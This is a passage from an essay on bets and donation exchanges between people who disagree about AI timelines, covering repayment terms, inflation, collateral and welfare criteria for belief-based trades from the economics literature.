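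Shah refused this offer because he was very pessimistic about his ability to do research he wasn't excited about. His 50% confidence interval was 10 to 100 times less impact, even if the person choosing the projects shared his timelines but not his research priorities. For comparison, Ines and Martin's work swap fails if they lose more than two thirds of their productivity. Shah's figure is a guess about one researcher, but it is a good reason to exchange money rather than research time if both are possible.

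Linch suggested that a bet on short timelines is partly a way to get money sooner, so Kokotajlo could look for altruists willing to lend against his future income. Kokotajlo replied that he wanted knowledge and help, not money. A donation exchange is therefore most useful to a person with short timelines whose projects lack funding, and much less useful to one who needs help from particular people.

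### Terms to settle

The three kinds of prepaid deal answer the main questions differently.

| | Caplan and Yudkowsky | Grilo and Colbourn | bruce and Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment is due if | AI hasn't ended the world | Colbourn or an heir is alive | More than a billion people are alive |
| Date | 1 January 2030 | January 2028 | July 2026 and January 2028 |
| Repayment before inflation | 2 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
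| Beneficiary | Caplan or his heirs | Grilo or an organisation he names | bruce or a charity bruce names |
| Form | Published informal terms | Informal signatures | Conditional gift deed |

The condition that decides whether the later payment is owed needs the most careful wording. A count of survivors is easy to check but misses disasters that leave people alive. If AI seized control of the world in 2027 and killed nobody, Colbourn would still owe Grilo the money. Alice and Bob's condition, an "existential catastrophe", would cover this case, but they might disagree about whether one had happened.

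They could use economic growth as the trigger instead. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet between, among others, the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The terms exclude a rebound from a recession, count only humans as people, and specify which official estimate settles a close result. Alice could promise to repay Bob only if growth had stayed below such a threshold. Bob should then ask for a larger repayment, since he would also lose his money if AI arrived and went well.

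The growth bet is a better model for wording an agreement than for timing its payments, because nobody pays in advance. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or existential risk. The charity would get the money only after explosive growth had begun, which may be too late for much of its work.

The repayment date also has to suit both sides. Colbourn would have preferred five years and accepted a shorter term with Grilo only to get the first deal done. A longer term gives a short-timeline donor more time to use the money and a greater chance of never having to repay it, but it also increases the lender's risk that the borrower will go broke or change their mind. Repayment in instalments is a reasonable compromise.

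To adjust for inflation, the parties should name a price index and a replacement for it. Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed to choose another index or ask a third party if the official one became unreliable. Grilo's deal adjusts a sum in euros by US prices, so it may not quite preserve what the money can buy in Europe. Even a perfect price index would not compensate a lender for missing a stock-market boom. If AI tripled share prices by 2028, Grilo would have done better to keep his fund. bruce mentions fixing the repayment in units of a stock-market index instead, though this might affect whether the deal is enforceable.

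Collateral was the hardest term for Colbourn to arrange. He considered offering his house in Manchester, but had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. One commenter warned that even an ordinary loan secured on the house might break the rules on mortgages or excessive interest. Escrow requires a trustworthy third party and ties up the money. An automated contract would have to hold cryptocurrency worth far more than the sum owed, in case prices fell. The growth bet has no escrow and relies entirely on the reputations of the people involved, even though one of them has staked $200,000.

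The beneficiary clause should name a default charity, as Grilo's does, and specify who chooses if that charity closes or the lender dies. It should also address what each side would have given anyway, a problem Ord calls counterfactual trust. If Alice would have supported global health in 2031 without the deal, her repayment adds nothing unless it comes on top of those gifts. Colbourn shares this concern and prefers partners who wouldn't otherwise have funded PauseAI. Tax can also reduce the gift. Grilo looked for a Dutch donor to pass his money to PauseAI's Dutch entity to reduce the tax, but couldn't find one.

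A deed may make the promise easier to enforce, but suing over a few thousand dollars could cost more than the lender would recover. The terms should at least say what happens if either person dies. For example, Yudkowsky's heir has to pay Caplan's heirs only after inheriting more than $200 from Yudkowsky. The terms should also name someone to settle disputes, and Alice and Bob should agree on that person before Bob pays. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* leaves its arbiter to be chosen later, by which time the two sides may not agree on anyone.

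## Telling a shared gain from a bet

Suppose that in the donation exchange, Bob gives $10,000 to AI safety now and Alice promises to give $20,000 to global health in five years. With the same forecasts as before, Alice thinks there is a 30% chance she will have to repay, for an expected payment of $6,000, while Bob puts the chance at 95% and expects global health to get $19,000. Both approve, but at least one of them is badly wrong, and if they agreed about the danger, one of them might refuse. Their approval may therefore reflect only their disagreement, so it is weak evidence that the deal does any good.

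### Agreeing for opposite reasons

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which the economist Philippe Mongin wrote in 1997 (Mongin 2015), gave this kind of agreement its name. Mongin imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to bring a flood of foreign products, people and techniques, which they welcome because they think their own way of life is backward. The others expect only a little more trade, which they welcome as a convenience that won't disturb a way of life they value. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is willing to build it. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat the citizens' agreement as a reason to pay for it.

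He argues that a preference gives an outsider a reason to act only through the reasons behind it, and here those reasons conflict. He concludes only that the agreement doesn't settle whether the bridge is a good idea, and he doesn't assume that anyone is irrational. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives a grimmer example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

The citizens disagree about what the bridge will do and about what they want, and the two disagreements cancel out. A money bet between Ines and Martin has the same structure, because they expect different results and want the money to go to different people.

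Mongin considered counting agreement only when people share the probabilities and values behind it. That rule is too strict here, because Ines and Martin disagree about timelines no matter what they trade.

### One belief under which everyone gains

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a less demanding test. A deal passes if everyone involved prefers it given their own beliefs, and if all of them would also expect to gain under some single belief, even if nobody holds it.

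In one of their examples, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They bet a dollar each, and each expects to end up with $1.33. But if they agreed on the probability, their expected holdings would add up to $2, so one could expect to gain only if the other expected to lose. In another example, Agnes is 90% sure that her start-up will make $10 million, but she won't risk $1 million of her own money on it. Barry thinks it has only a 30% chance, but he doesn't mind risk, so he will put up the money in return for half the profit. If Barry shared Agnes's optimism, he would like the deal even more, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

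Gilboa and colleagues don't object to trades based on different tastes, such as swapping an apple for a banana, because tastes can't be wrong. They prove that a pure bet, in which people with secure holdings only move money between themselves, always fails the test. An outsider can apply the test without knowing what the parties believe, as long as their values are clear.

A bad deal can pass, though. In another of their examples, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units and consider a joint investment. Abigail is certain it will pay her 3 and Bart nothing, and Bart is certain of the reverse. In a third possible outcome, each would get 4. Both rule that outcome out, but the investment passes because both would gain if it were likely. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that when two people flatly contradict each other, an outsider should also doubt what they agree on.

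One of Mongin's examples supports them by showing that the truth can lie outside the range of people's opinions. Two people each privately draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls, and both happen to draw white. Each assumes the other drew black, so both say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone who hears both answers can work out that the number is two. But Gilboa and colleagues concede that someone could justify a deal by adding an imaginary outcome in which everyone enjoys eternal bliss, so the parties need to agree beforehand on which outcomes are possible.

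In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may be too narrow for people who don't assign precise probabilities, as many people don't when they think about AI.

### Which of the deals pass

The work swap passes easily, because it produces more of both kinds of work no matter when AI arrives. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) suggests a stricter condition, that everyone should prefer the deal under each party's actual belief. The swap meets this condition too.

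Suppose Ines bets Martin $1,000 at even odds that AI will arrive within five years, and that a dollar is worth the same to each of them whenever they receive it. Ines puts the probability at 63%, so she expects to win $260 on average. Martin puts it at 15%, so he expects to win $700. If they used the same probability, whatever it was, one would expect to lose exactly what the other expected to win, so the bet offers no shared gain.

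The donation exchange is harder to classify. Suppose Alice would still favour AI safety, and Bob global health, even if they agreed about the danger. Without the exchange, Bob would give his $10,000 to global health straight away, where it would do as much good as the same sum given in five years.

If both put the chance of survival at 90%, the expected repayment is $18,000. Bob gains, because his cause gives up only $10,000. Alice gains only if each dollar for AI safety now is worth more to her than $1.80 in five years.

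| Shared chance of survival | Expected repayment | Does Bob gain? | Alice gains if a dollar now is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $19,000 | Yes | $1.90 later |
| 90% | $18,000 | Yes | $1.80 later |
| 60% | $12,000 | Yes | $1.20 later |
| 30% | $6,000 | No | $0.60 later |

The exchange passes if there is some chance of repayment at which Alice and Bob would both gain if they agreed on it. Bob needs that chance to be above 50%, and Alice then gains only if she values a dollar now more than a dollar later. If her only reason to accept is that she doesn't expect to repay, a dollar is worth the same to her now or later, so they can't both gain at any chance they agree on, and the exchange is just a bet. If a new safety organisation can't hire anyone without her money this year, the exchange is more like an ordinary loan, from which both sides can gain because they need the money at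 different times.

When Alice values the early gift, she should ask whether she would still pay $1.80 later for each early dollar if she thought the risk was 10% instead of 70%. At the lower risk, there is less danger for the gift to prevent. Colbourn could ask the same question about his deal with Grilo, which also repays twice the original gift.

### Judging a deal under every average of the beliefs

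*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Stiglitz was 90% sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Wilson was 90% sure that it didn't. They bet $100, agreeing to cut the pillow open to find out and that the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

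The criterion compares arrangements under every weighted average of the two people's beliefs, including each person's own. One arrangement is better than another if it gives at least as much total expected welfare under every average, and more under at least one. A second version avoids adding up people's welfare. An arrangement is inefficient if, under every average, some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can be different for each average. An arrangement is efficient if no such alternative exists under any average.

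An outsider may be sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted without knowing whose, so a verdict should hold whichever person is right. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this belief-neutral criterion is paternalistic, since it ignores what people want given their own beliefs. Under the no-betting test, the pillow bet isn't an improvement, but neither is calling it off, because both men want to go ahead. Under the belief-neutral criterion, calling it off is better.

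The criterion often doesn't rank a bet as better or worse than not betting. Suppose Wilson thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, and that destroying a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society. The bet then does good if Wilson is right and harm if Stiglitz is, so the criterion ranks it neither above nor below not betting.

Sorting by belief has the same problem when we compare it with the planned split. In the earlier example of a hundred people, the camps put weights of 0.9 and 0.3 on AI safety, so an average of the two can fall anywhere in between. The even split from sorting scores 7.07 at every weight. The planned split of 69 to 31 scores more than that at weights above about 0.55 and less at weights below it, so neither split is better under every average.

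The second version of the criterion doesn't separate the even split from the planned split either, because the even split is the best possible at a weight of 0.5 and the planned split is the best at 0.6. Sending everyone into AI safety is inefficient, because some other split scores higher at every weight in the range. Even at 0.9, moving one person to pandemic work raises the score slightly.

The case for the planned split therefore also depends on assuming that weights near the consensus of 0.6 are more plausible than weights near either end, or at least that the two ends are equally plausible. Someone who accepts only conclusions that hold under every average has no reason to overrule two equal camps that favour different causes.

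Sorting can fail the criterion when one camp is much larger than the other but their opinions are close. Suppose 90 people put a weight of 0.55 on AI safety, 10 put a weight of 0.45 on it, and nobody responds to crowding. Sorting sends 90 people into AI safety, but the best number is between 40 and 60 under every average of their views.

### What can be said for deals based on belief

**Bets reveal what people think.** Gilboa and colleagues prove that the deals their test rejects are the ones that reveal a difference in beliefs. Someone who saw such a deal could design a further bet that both parties would accept. Brunnermeier and colleagues add that the prospect of winning a bet encourages people to gather information, which others can then use. This defence holds up well when third parties are involved, because they learn from the bet too. But Ines and Martin could reveal their disagreement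 with a small public bet of their own spending money, without moving donations that would have paid for pandemic work.

**Bets move money to people who prove right.** Suppose Ines and Martin each have $1,000 to give, Ines to AI safety and Martin to pandemic work. Ines bets Martin that AI will pass some milestone within two years, and the winner's cause gets all the money. If AI passes the milestone, a dollar does three units of good in AI safety and one in pandemic work. If it doesn't, the reverse is true. Giving $1,000 to each cause produces 4,000 units of good either way, while the bet produces 6,000. The bet is therefore a real gain whatever single probability we use for the milestone, and the benefit goes to other people.

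This works only if the bet ends while the money can still be useful, which rules out betting on the catastrophe itself. The result must also indicate where money is needed, because one lucky win is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If Ines and Martin would both follow the evidence, they could get the same outcome without betting by each waiting two years and then giving to whichever cause looked better.

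**People may be entitled to act on their own beliefs.** Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs*, asks why society should stop two investors who know that they disagree and still want to trade. He sees beliefs and tastes as equally personal. He points out that someone who thinks an outcome unlikely can make the same choices as someone who cares less about money in that outcome, so it is hard to ban one reason for trading and allow the other. Gilboa and colleagues answer that someone's probabilities, unlike a liking for apples, can be mistaken, so people can sensibly criticise them or ask an expert for better ones.

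Crès and Tvede (2018) offer a more formal defence in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*. They think a regulator should allow any trade between people who share a belief, and should also allow several such trades submitted together. If the regulator allows two unrelated trades together, it should also allow either one alone. They prove that a regulator who accepts all three rules must allow every voluntary trade.

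To see why, suppose two pairs of people make harmless insurance deals. The members of each pair share a belief, but the two pairs disagree. The regulator has to allow both deals together. The four people could reach the same final holdings if the two who needed insurance traded with each other and the other two made a pure bet. By the last rule, the regulator must then allow the bet alone. That rule seems the easiest to reject, because the reason to allow the combined trade was that two people needed insurance. Without them, the other two can't both gain at any shared probability.

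The argument from entitlement is much weaker for donations and careers than in financial markets. Duffie explicitly sets aside harm to third parties, and in Crès and Tvede's model the traders care only about their own consumption. Gilboa and colleagues note that even someone who would let people bet on their own beliefs shouldn't let a pension fund do so with other people's savings. Donors, unlike fund managers, use their own money, but the people who might die in a pandemic or an AI catastrophe bear most of the consequences and haven't agreed to the trade.

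Alice is free to make the exchange with Bob, but that doesn't give a funder a reason to match it. She should also consider how she expects it to affect the people Bob wants to help. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest judging harm to others by the beliefs of the person who causes it. Alice expects the exchange to take $10,000 from global health and return $6,000 on average, so she should go ahead only if she thinks the early money for AI safety is worth both that loss and the cost to her.
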